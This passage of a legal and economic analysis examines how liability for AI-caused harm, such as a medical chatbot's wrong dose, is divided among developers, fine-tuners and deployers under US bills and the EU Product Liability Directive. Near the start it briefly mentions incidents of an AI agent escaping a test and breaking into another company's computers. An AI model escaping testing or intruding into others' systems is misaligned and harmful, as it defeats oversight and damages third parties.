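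That would suit a case in which an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers. Jacobs cited such incidents as a reason for the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The victim might not have to work out which safety measure the developer neglected. The overdose fits less well, because the model answered a question the patient had asked it, and that is probably not an action against a third party.

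Fine-tuning would complicate even the hacking case. If a fine-tuner's training made the agent more aggressive, the original developer would argue that the agent was no longer its model. A rule based on unintended actions must also specify whose intentions count, since the fine-tuner may have wanted behaviour that the developer tried to prevent.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

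### What carries over into 2027?

Bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Someone other than Durbin, who did not seek re-election, would have to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act in the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act would be set back less, because it was still a discussion draft on 4 December. Even if it passed early in 2027, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as Hashim and colleagues note. The two Illinois bills face a similar deadline, since the General Assembly that received them also ends in January. These deadlines don't affect Colorado's and California's statutes.

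Congress could still override state laws, and several proposals in 2026 would have done so:

- **March:** The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would override certain state AI rules but allow stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm thinks its savings clause may leave substantial room for general state law.
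- **June:** Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override of state laws, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- **September:** Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies together with an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

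Under the June wording, Colorado's documentation duties for developers might have been vulnerable. California's statute would have been safer, since it limits what defendants can argue after an injury and also covers companies that merely use AI. Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI development.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 also challenged state AI laws, but it did not address liability for harm from AI products, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute in any case.

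By December 2026 the leading federal proposals had moved away from overriding state law. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling".

A federal floor could still override state laws that protect developers. If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, the new federal claim would probably conflict with the shield in Illinois SB 3444 and override it. Colorado's intended-use limit would be more likely to survive because it applies only to claims under state anti-discrimination law. The rejected applicant could then have no claim against the vendor under section 1707 but a possible federal claim over the same biased tool, since the AI LEAD Act covers financial injury and foreseeable misuse.

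## How does European law divide the same loss?

The European Union treats AI systems as products, a question Congress hasn't decided. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to impose strict liability for defective products in their national laws. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. A patient in Munich would sue under the German version.

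American states differ on joint and several liability, but the Directive applies it to all liable manufacturers. Each manufacturer's percentage share therefore matters only when the manufacturers divide the damages among themselves.

The new rules apply to products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original date by one day. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. If a developer released its base model in 2025 and a fine-tuner sells a medical version in 2027, an injured patient may have an easier claim against the fine-tuner than against the developer.

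Information is still not a product, which could matter for chatbots. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is also only information. The patient could answer that her complaint is about the software that produced the dose. Her argument seems better, since the rules would otherwise cover little of what a chatbot does, but no court has applied them yet.

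### Which companies have to pay

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of any defective component that made the product defective. Components can be intangible, so a base model inside a medical chatbot should qualify. The company that builds the chatbot is liable for the whole product, including defects that come from the base model.

Under Article 8(2), a company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. So does a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on the product. A clinic chain that gives the chatbot its own name and logo could therefore be strictly liable even though it did none of the training.

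Without that branding, the clinic chain's liability probably depends on ordinary national law. In *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v. Dutrueux* (2011), a defective heated mattress burned a 13-year-old during surgery in France. The Court of Justice held that the European product rules did not govern the hospital's liability, because it had used the mattress to provide a service. France could still make the hospital liable under its own rules. The California court in *Silverhart* similarly distinguished using a needle from selling one.

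Four further articles deal with dividing the loss:

- **Article 12:** Companies that are liable under the Directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.
- **Article 13:** A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim. The victim's own fault can.
- **Article 14:** A company that has paid the victim can seek recourse from the others, meaning reimbursement in whole or part.
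- **Article 15:** No contract or national law can limit or exclude liability to the victim.

The European Union left national law to decide how companies divide the loss between them. Under Germany's 1989 product liability statute, for example, each company's share depends mainly on how far that company caused the damage. This test resembles the second factor in section 8 of the American Restatement on apportionment.

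Article 12(2) lets small software companies use contracts to protect themselves from recourse claims. If a large telehealth company builds a small firm's model into its app, the two can agree that the large company won't seek reimbursement from the small firm for a defect in the model. The patient can still sue the small firm.

### Defences that replace percentages

Under the Directive, a company that proves an Article 11 defence owes the victim nothing, but a liable company that can't prove one may have to pay her the full award. An American jury, by contrast, can reduce a developer's share.

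A component maker avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. If the fine-tuner orders a version of the base model that does not refuse dosing questions, and the developer supplies it, the developer could use this defense by pointing to the fine-tuner's instructions. The result would probably be similar under section 5 of the American Restatement on products liability, because building a part to the buyer's specifications is not substantial participation.

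A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor and an old, faulty brake. But fine-tuning often changes parameters throughout a model, so no part is obviously untouched, and a court would probably have to compare the models' answers. If the base and fine-tuned models give the same wrong dose equally often, the fine-tuner can reasonably argue that its changes did not affect that part.

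Only modifiers have this defence. A company that builds someone else's component into its own product is also liable for the component's defects. The fine-tuner will therefore argue that it modified an existing product, and the patient will argue that it made a new one with the base model as a component. The text leaves unclear which description is correct. Someone who retrains a model and publishes the new weights looks more like a modifier, while a firm that sells a complete medical app looks more like a manufacturer.

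Developers can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when they released the model. They have to prove this, so they have a good reason to keep copies of old versions. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It would rarely help with fragile refusals, because researchers have already described the problem. Nor can a small firm rely on its own ignorance, since the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone.

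### Control after release

A developer can't defend itself by arguing that the defect appeared after release if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the developer's control. The definition of control is broad enough to include being able to supply updates, and authorising or consenting to someone else's modification.

A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers has presumably consented to their changes, so it could be liable for a danger a customer added unless it can use the component maker's defence. Most American courts would be less likely to hold a developer liable for an ability that somebody else trained into its model.

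Consent is harder to judge when a developer releases open weights. Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. But a typical open-source licence expressly permits modification. If that counts as consent, the developer might be liable for changes made by thousands of strangers. A court could avoid this result by requiring consent to the specific change.

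Liability for updates is simpler. A developer that never fixes a known security flaw in its published model may be liable for the missing update, but it has a much better defence if it publishes a fix and a clinic doesn't install it.

The definition of substantial modification also creates a difficulty like the one in the AI LEAD Act. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. If a developer's risk assessment predicts that others will remove the model's refusals, removing them may therefore not count as substantial. This matters less than under the American bill, because a fine-tuner that sells the result under its own name is likely to be a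 manufacturer anyway.

### The overdose in Europe

Suppose the patient in the running example lives in a member state that has adopted the new rules. Her loss is €1,000,000, national law compensates her fully for pain and suffering, and a court reduces the award by 5% for her own fault. Whom she can sue under the Directive depends on the source of the overdose.

| What went wrong | Developer | Fine-tuner |
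|---|---|---|
| The base model already contained the wrong dose | Liable | Liable as the maker of a finished product, but may escape as a modifier |
| The fine-tuner's data contained the wrong dose, and the base model's refusals were adequate | Not liable | Liable |
| The refusals could not survive ordinary fine-tuning | Liable if that made the base model defective | Liable |

In the last case, she can collect €950,000 from the developer even if the fine-tuner is bankrupt. She would recover $500,000 in an American state with several liability and $770,000 in California. The European result matches what she would recover under joint and several liability, the most generous American rule.

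The developer would then seek part of the €950,000 from the clinic chain. Article 14 gives the developer no claim if the chain is liable only for carelessness under national law, so any recovery depends on that country's rules about contribution. If those rules let a court compare the two companies' fault, the developer bears €380,000 and the chain €570,000, the same split as under American joint and several liability. If they allow no claim, the developer bears the full €950,000.

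The patient does worse if the wrong dose came from the bankrupt fine-tuner's own data. She then has no solvent defendant under the Directive and must prove the clinic chain's fault under national law. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but they don't have to.

Warnings also have less effect than in the United States, because under the Directive a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer's precautions might reduce its share in a recourse claim, but they would not reduce what the patient could collect from the developer.

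The results differ most when a user commits a crime. In the earlier poisoning example, the three companies together owed $400,000 under several liability, and nothing if the husband's crime was a superseding cause. Under Article 13, the husband's conduct would not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes, so the patient could collect the full €1,000,000. The recitals' example of a third party exploiting a security flaw suggests that deliberate wrongdoing doesn't release the manufacturer either. The patient would still have to prove that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which would be difficult if it merely repeated facts from a drug leaflet.

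Proving a defect should be easier than before. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, such as the developer's test results. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the model was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. Developers can rebut these presumptions.

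### Free software in a commercial product

Article 2(2) of the Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who posts an open-source model for fun is not liable under the Directive. If a company builds the student's model into a medical product, the company is liable for any defect in that product. The company can't recover from the student under Article 14, because the student is not liable under Article 8.

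If the original developer in the running example were that student and the fine-tuner went bankrupt, the patient could again sue only the clinic chain, apart from bringing a negligence claim against the student under national law. The exemption covers only strict liability, so it is much narrower than the general immunity that Choi criticises.

The rules cover products that businesses supply free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so being free is not enough to qualify for the exemption. Covered products probably include weights that promote a paid service, as under the American Restatement. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

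Some open-weight models may not count as "free and open-source". The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, modify and redistribute. A model might not meet that description if its developer keeps the training code private or forbids medical use in the licence, even if the developer earns nothing. A non-commercial developer could therefore lose its exemption by adding a licence restriction meant to prevent harm.

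### Losses outside the Directive

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Personal injury includes psychological harm that doctors recognise as a medical condition. Damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work doesn't count. The European Union prohibits national caps on liability but lets each country decide how to calculate compensation and whether it covers non-material losses such as pain.

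Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves for a claim. The rules would therefore not cover Derek Mobley's rejected job applications or Jake Moffatt's air fare. They also would not cover a hospital company's losses after a criminal used an AI model to break into its computers, because only natural persons can claim. These victims would have to claim under another law.

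### A compute test for a different question

Under the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI before anyone is hurt, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become a "provider" of a model, with duties such as keeping technical documentation. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the guidelines use a third of a fixed amount instead.

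If training the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it for medical advice might take 10²⁰ operations, one twenty-thousandth of the threshold, so the fine-tuner does not become a provider of a general-purpose model. The fine-tuner can still be liable as the manufacturer of a defective medical product, because a small amount of training can teach a model the wrong dose or, as Hacker and Holweg recognise, remove its safeguards.

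Conversely, a company that used half the computing power of a model's original training to teach it several new languages would become a provider with duties for that modification, but it would owe no compensation unless a defect injured someone.

A fine-tuner might argue that the guideline sets the threshold for a substantial modification under product safety law, which the Directive would adopt. That argument seems weak, since the guideline identifies who has duties for a model and doesn't measure whether a product has become more dangerous. The AI Act separately defines substantial modification for finished systems, and courts may well use that definition for high-risk systems.

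The two laws do connect, because breaking one can help prove a claim under the other. If a company breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, the court must presume that its product was defective. Breaking a rule on testing medical systems could trigger the presumption, but lacking a copyright policy would not.

### Gaps in national law

National law still largely governs claims against a careless deployer. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some of these claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. This would have helped the patient most against the clinic chain, which the product rules may not cover.

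The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Her answer doesn't deal with compensation, since a company can comply with safety rules and still injure someone. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discussed how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the AI value chain.

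Member states have until 9 December to put the new product rules into national law, and many were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its statute on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria had still not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December.

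National laws implementing the Directive will also differ somewhat, even though it generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland will keep holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany mostly lets them raise this as a defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to rely on the presumptions about complex products, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

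One private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until a country has adopted it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient might have to rely on the old statute even for a model released on 10 December. Its courts would have to interpret that statute in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows, but they could not rewrite it.

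## Which division of liability gives the best incentives for safety?

The American and European rules determine who pays after an injury and also affect what companies do beforehand. A developer that expects to pay for an overdose has a reason to prevent it. Economists therefore judge a liability rule largely by the precautions it leads to. Each company should take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and skip those that cost more.

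### A $90,000 precaution

Suppose the developer in the running example learns that its model's refusals have a 5% chance of failing after medical fine-tuning. If they fail, ten patients will suffer overdoses costing $1,000,000 each. Extra safety training would cut the chance of failure to 3% and cost $90,000. The training is worth buying because it would reduce the expected harm by $200,000, from $500,000 to $300,000.

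Whether the developer buys it depends on how much the developer itself would save. The table assumes that the patients are blameless and that the developer's share is 20% unless it has to cover the whole loss.

| Rule | Expected cost without training | Expected cost with training | Developer saves | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a fixed 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | No |
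| Negligence, several liability | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | Yes, barely |
| Negligence, joint and several liability, others can't pay | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability for the whole loss | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

A developer that always pays a fifth of the harm will spend a dollar on safety only if it prevents at least five dollars of harm. The training prevents about $2.20 of harm per dollar spent, so this developer won't pay for it. A negligence rule works better here because a careful developer owes nothing, even for the accidents that still happen.

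Under joint and several liability, carelessness costs the developer $500,000 only if the other companies cannot pay. If they are solvent, the developer can recover their shares through contribution, and carelessness costs it $100,000 again.

These figures rest on the generous assumptions that the developer knows the probabilities and cares only about money, every patient sues, lawsuits cost nothing, damages equal the harm, and courts never make mistakes. A careless developer also pays for every accident, including the three in five that the training would not have prevented.

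### Mistakes and missing proof

Under several liability, buying the training leaves the developer only $10,000 better off, so small changes can reverse its decision. If patients can prove carelessness only 80% of the time, carelessness costs the developer $80,000 and it skips the training. It also skips the training if a jury has a 20% chance of wrongly finding it careless anyway, because that risk costs a careful developer $12,000 on average and reduces what the training saves to $88,000.

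Causation could matter even more. If the developer pays only for accidents the training would have prevented, carelessness costs it $40,000. But based on these statistics, there is only a 40% chance that the training would have prevented a given overdose, which is below the more-likely-than-not standard. Without better evidence, patients would recover nothing, so the developer would pay nothing for its carelessness.

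When the other companies are insolvent, joint liability is much less sensitive to these problems. The developer would buy the training even if patients could prove carelessness only one time in five. But when courts make mistakes, joint liability can lead developers to buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose the training cost $300,000, more than the harm it would prevent, and courts wrongly treated skipping it as careless. A developer facing $500,000 in damages would buy it anyway, while one facing $100,000 would skip it and pay the damages.

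### When several companies can act

*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) distinguishes precautions that can replace each other from those that work only in combination.

When either of two companies could prevent a harm on its own, liability should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the one that can prevent it at the lowest cost. For example, a fine-tuner could correct its dosing table, or a clinic chain could have a pharmacist check every dose. Splitting the loss equally gives each company only half the benefit of acting, and each may hope the other will act instead. If courts can't easily identify the least-cost avoider, the law can assign liability to one company in advance and let the companies shift it by contract.

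Other accidents can be prevented only if every company is careful. A self-driving car, for example, needs both reliable sensors and working software. Dividing the loss works poorly here, even under strict liability, because a company that prevents an accident saves only its own share of the damages. A company may also see no point in being careful if it doubts that the other will be.

In theory, each careless company could instead pay for all the harm that a lack of care adds. Buiten and colleagues use an accident that costs €1 million and has a 5% chance of happening, or 3% if both companies are careful. Carelessness accounts for two fifths of the risk, so if both companies were careless, each would pay €400,000 after an accident, for a total of €800,000.

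Under this rule, the developer in the $10 million example would pay $4 million per accident. Its expected payment would be $200,000, equal to the expected harm the training prevents. But if a court charged the developer only two fifths of its 20% share, its expected payment would fall to $40,000 and it would skip the training. The rule can also overcharge: if three companies were careless, their payments would total $12 million, more than the patients lost. Buiten and colleagues also acknowledge that courts seldom know the probabilities the rule requires.

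Their simpler suggestion is to make a company fully liable if it can't prove that it took care. A careful developer would then avoid liability whatever the fine-tuner did, so it would not have to trust the fine-tuner before spending money on safety. This again requires evidence of care that a court can check.

### What companies can change by contract

Companies can sometimes offset a poor division of liability through their contracts with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In this model, if the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and no company's profits or spending on safety change.

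The same thing could happen in the example. When the developer is strictly liable for 20%, the training saves it $40,000, so it needs another $50,000 to make the purchase worthwhile. The companies that bear the other 80% would save $160,000, so they should be willing to pay that $50,000.

In practice, forty medical firms might use the model, and each would prefer the others to pay. Tsoy finds a similar problem. The provider may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit to its customers, even though together they would be willing to pay for more.

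A developer that publishes weights may have no customers to bargain with, so the legal division of liability probably matters most for open weights and for customers too small to negotiate. In Tsoy's model, total spending on safety is generally lower when firms use an open-weight model, but this follows partly from the assumption that nobody upstream does extra safety work on it.

### Four ways to divide liability

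The case for putting most liability on developers is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that developers control a system's design, training data and safety protocols, while users usually lack both expertise and control. One improvement to a base model can also protect every clinic that uses it. But Haykel mainly compares developers with users, and a clinic chain can do much more to prevent harm than a user can. If the chain bears no liability, it has little financial reason to take precautions such as paying a pharmacist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the economist Steven Shavell's work that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party with no liability is likely to do too little.

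Others would start with the deployer, which chooses where to use the model and profits from it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that decide how carefully to check AI systems' work. They check less when they have to pay for less of the resulting harm, and stop checking if they pay for none of it. The paper's remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance. These would encourage the clinic chain to hire the pharmacist, but they wouldn't make the base model's refusals more robust. The developer has a reason to improve those refusals only if the chain can recover money from it or switch to a safer model. A chain that can do neither may use less AI, even where AI would help patients.

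Assigning responsibility according to actual control avoids choosing one type of company in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping primary responsibility on the business using the AI. The paper is about regulation rather than compensation, and Microsoft funded the research, but the same factors would make sense to a jury.

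However, this approach can reward a company for giving up control, for example by no longer monitoring users. Similarly, Buiten and colleagues expect that if the law made producers liable for all harm caused by fully autonomous systems, producers would stop describing their systems that way and write long manuals telling users when to supervise them. Even if courts considered the control a company could have kept, they would struggle with a risk that arises only when several companies' work is combined, since perhaps none of the companies controlled it.

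The remaining approach is joint liability for every careless company. After their experiment with mock jurors, Nguyen and colleagues proposed this for indivisible injuries caused by two or more parties that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. There are precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability in negligence cases but make exceptions for some pollution. As worded, the proposal covers deployers and users, so a legislature would need to add developers and fine-tuners to cover the whole supply chain.

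*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests following another pollution law, the US Superfund rules on cleaning up contaminated sites, and putting the burden on each contributor to dispute its share of the liability. This would help a patient who can't find out what happened inside any of the companies.

Joint liability can be harsh on a company whose mistake was minor. The developer might owe $10 million because its warning was a few weeks late and everyone else went bankrupt. It could respond by refusing to serve small medical firms or, more usefully, by requiring them to carry insurance. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't easily do either.

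For injuries like the overdose, joint liability for careless companies still seems the best of the four options when one of the companies is likely to be insolvent. It keeps every company at risk of liability, but a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. It mainly requires a reasonably clear standard of care, because getting that standard wrong does more harm under joint liability.

### Small firms, open research and insurance

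Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries that liability will do more to stop useful products than to make them safer. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers all had some protection from lawsuits. His examples show that protected industries can innovate, but they don't show that liability would have prevented that innovation. Buiten and colleagues note that liability can encourage safer designs and make customers more willing to adopt a new technology.

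Ball's concern is strongest when strict liability applies to open research. Suppose a university lab publishes the model in the example and earns nothing from it. If the lab is strictly liable for the whole loss, it should expect to pay $300,000 even after buying the training, so it might reasonably decide not to publish. Under negligence, a careful lab would face only legal costs.

A small company may have the opposite problem, that it has too little to lose. If a five-person fine-tuning firm has $500,000 in assets, its expected loss from a 5% chance of disaster is at most $25,000, so it would skip a $90,000 precaution under every rule in the table. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint liability could slow down smaller firms, but think that stronger reasons to prevent and insure against harm outweigh this drawback. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that damages can't give even a large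 developer enough reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that there was money for patients, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check the firm's precautions. Suppose the small firm is strictly liable for the whole $10 million and must insure against it. Ignoring overheads and profit, the insurer would charge $500,000 without the precaution and $300,000 with it, so taking the precaution would cut the firm's premium by $200,000. But if the insurer can't tell whether the firm took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm saves nothing. Buiten and colleagues warn that compulsory insurance can weaken incentives for this reason.

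Even the lower premium might put the firm out of business. That would be a loss if its product did more good than harm, but not if the firm could profit only by leaving patients to bear the risk.

### Immunity in return for safety work

Some proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. Haykel discusses two bills from 2025. California's SB 813 would let private organisations chartered by the state's attorney general audit and certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed documentation and don't act recklessly or fraudulently.

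These bargains could reveal problems before anyone is hurt, and companies might be more open if they feared lawsuits less. But Haykel points out that auditors who depend on developers for business may compete by being lenient, and that new models can quickly make an audit obsolete.

In the example, a fully immune developer saves nothing by buying the $90,000 training if the audit doesn't require it. Capping damages only partly solves this problem. With a $1 million cap, skipping the training would cost the developer at most $50,000 in expected damages, so it still wouldn't buy the training.

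Haykel also considers limiting immunity to claims from parties that have a contract with the developer, which seems easier to defend. The clinic chain could negotiate a lower price or an indemnity in exchange for giving up its claims, and the patients, who negotiated nothing, could still sue. Even without immunity, a developer could receive some credit for passing an audit, since the audit would be evidence of reasonable care.

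### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund pays victims without deciding who was careless. The US vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government doesn't find that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the overdose patients without first comparing the fault of three companies.

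It would be harder to decide how much each company should contribute. Vaccines cause a fairly limited range of injuries, while AI systems can cause many kinds, and Haykel notes that there isn't enough data to price them. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising riskier ones. If every developer pays the same amount however careful it is, a developer again saves no money by doing the training.

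A fund that pays claims first and then seeks the money from the responsible companies would preserve more of the incentive for safety. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund works this way. For AI, such a fund could cover a bankrupt fine-tuner's share while making the solvent companies pay theirs. The fund's lawyers would have to argue about each company's percentage of fault, but patients would be paid before that was settled.

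### Companies that would rather not know

The example assumed that the developer knew about the weak refusals. In reality it might have to pay $2,000 for a test to find out, and patients could use the results as evidence against it if it didn't fix the problem.

Suppose that patients could prove carelessness only half the time if the developer never ran the test. Under several liability, not testing would cost the developer $50,000 on average, while testing and fixing the problem would cost $92,000, so it would do better not to test. Under joint liability with insolvent co-defendants, not testing would cost $250,000, so the developer would test. Strict liability for the whole loss would also give it a reason to test, since ignorance would be no defence, though a record of ignoring the results could still lead to punitive damages.

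Haykel suggests that courts could presume a developer liable if an AI agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and injured someone. The developer could rebut this by showing that it had met the standards. Suppose best practice included testing a model after sample fine-tuning, and the presumption raised the patients' chance of winning from 50% to 95%. Skipping the test would then cost the developer $95,000, slightly more than testing and fixing the problem.

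The same worry about creating evidence may stop a developer from asking fine-tuners and clinics what has gone wrong. American evidence law addresses a similar problem by generally barring victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. A legislature could give similar protection to reports that a developer promptly passes on to everyone using the model. Some patients would lose useful evidence, but other clinics would learn about the danger in time to switch off dosing advice.
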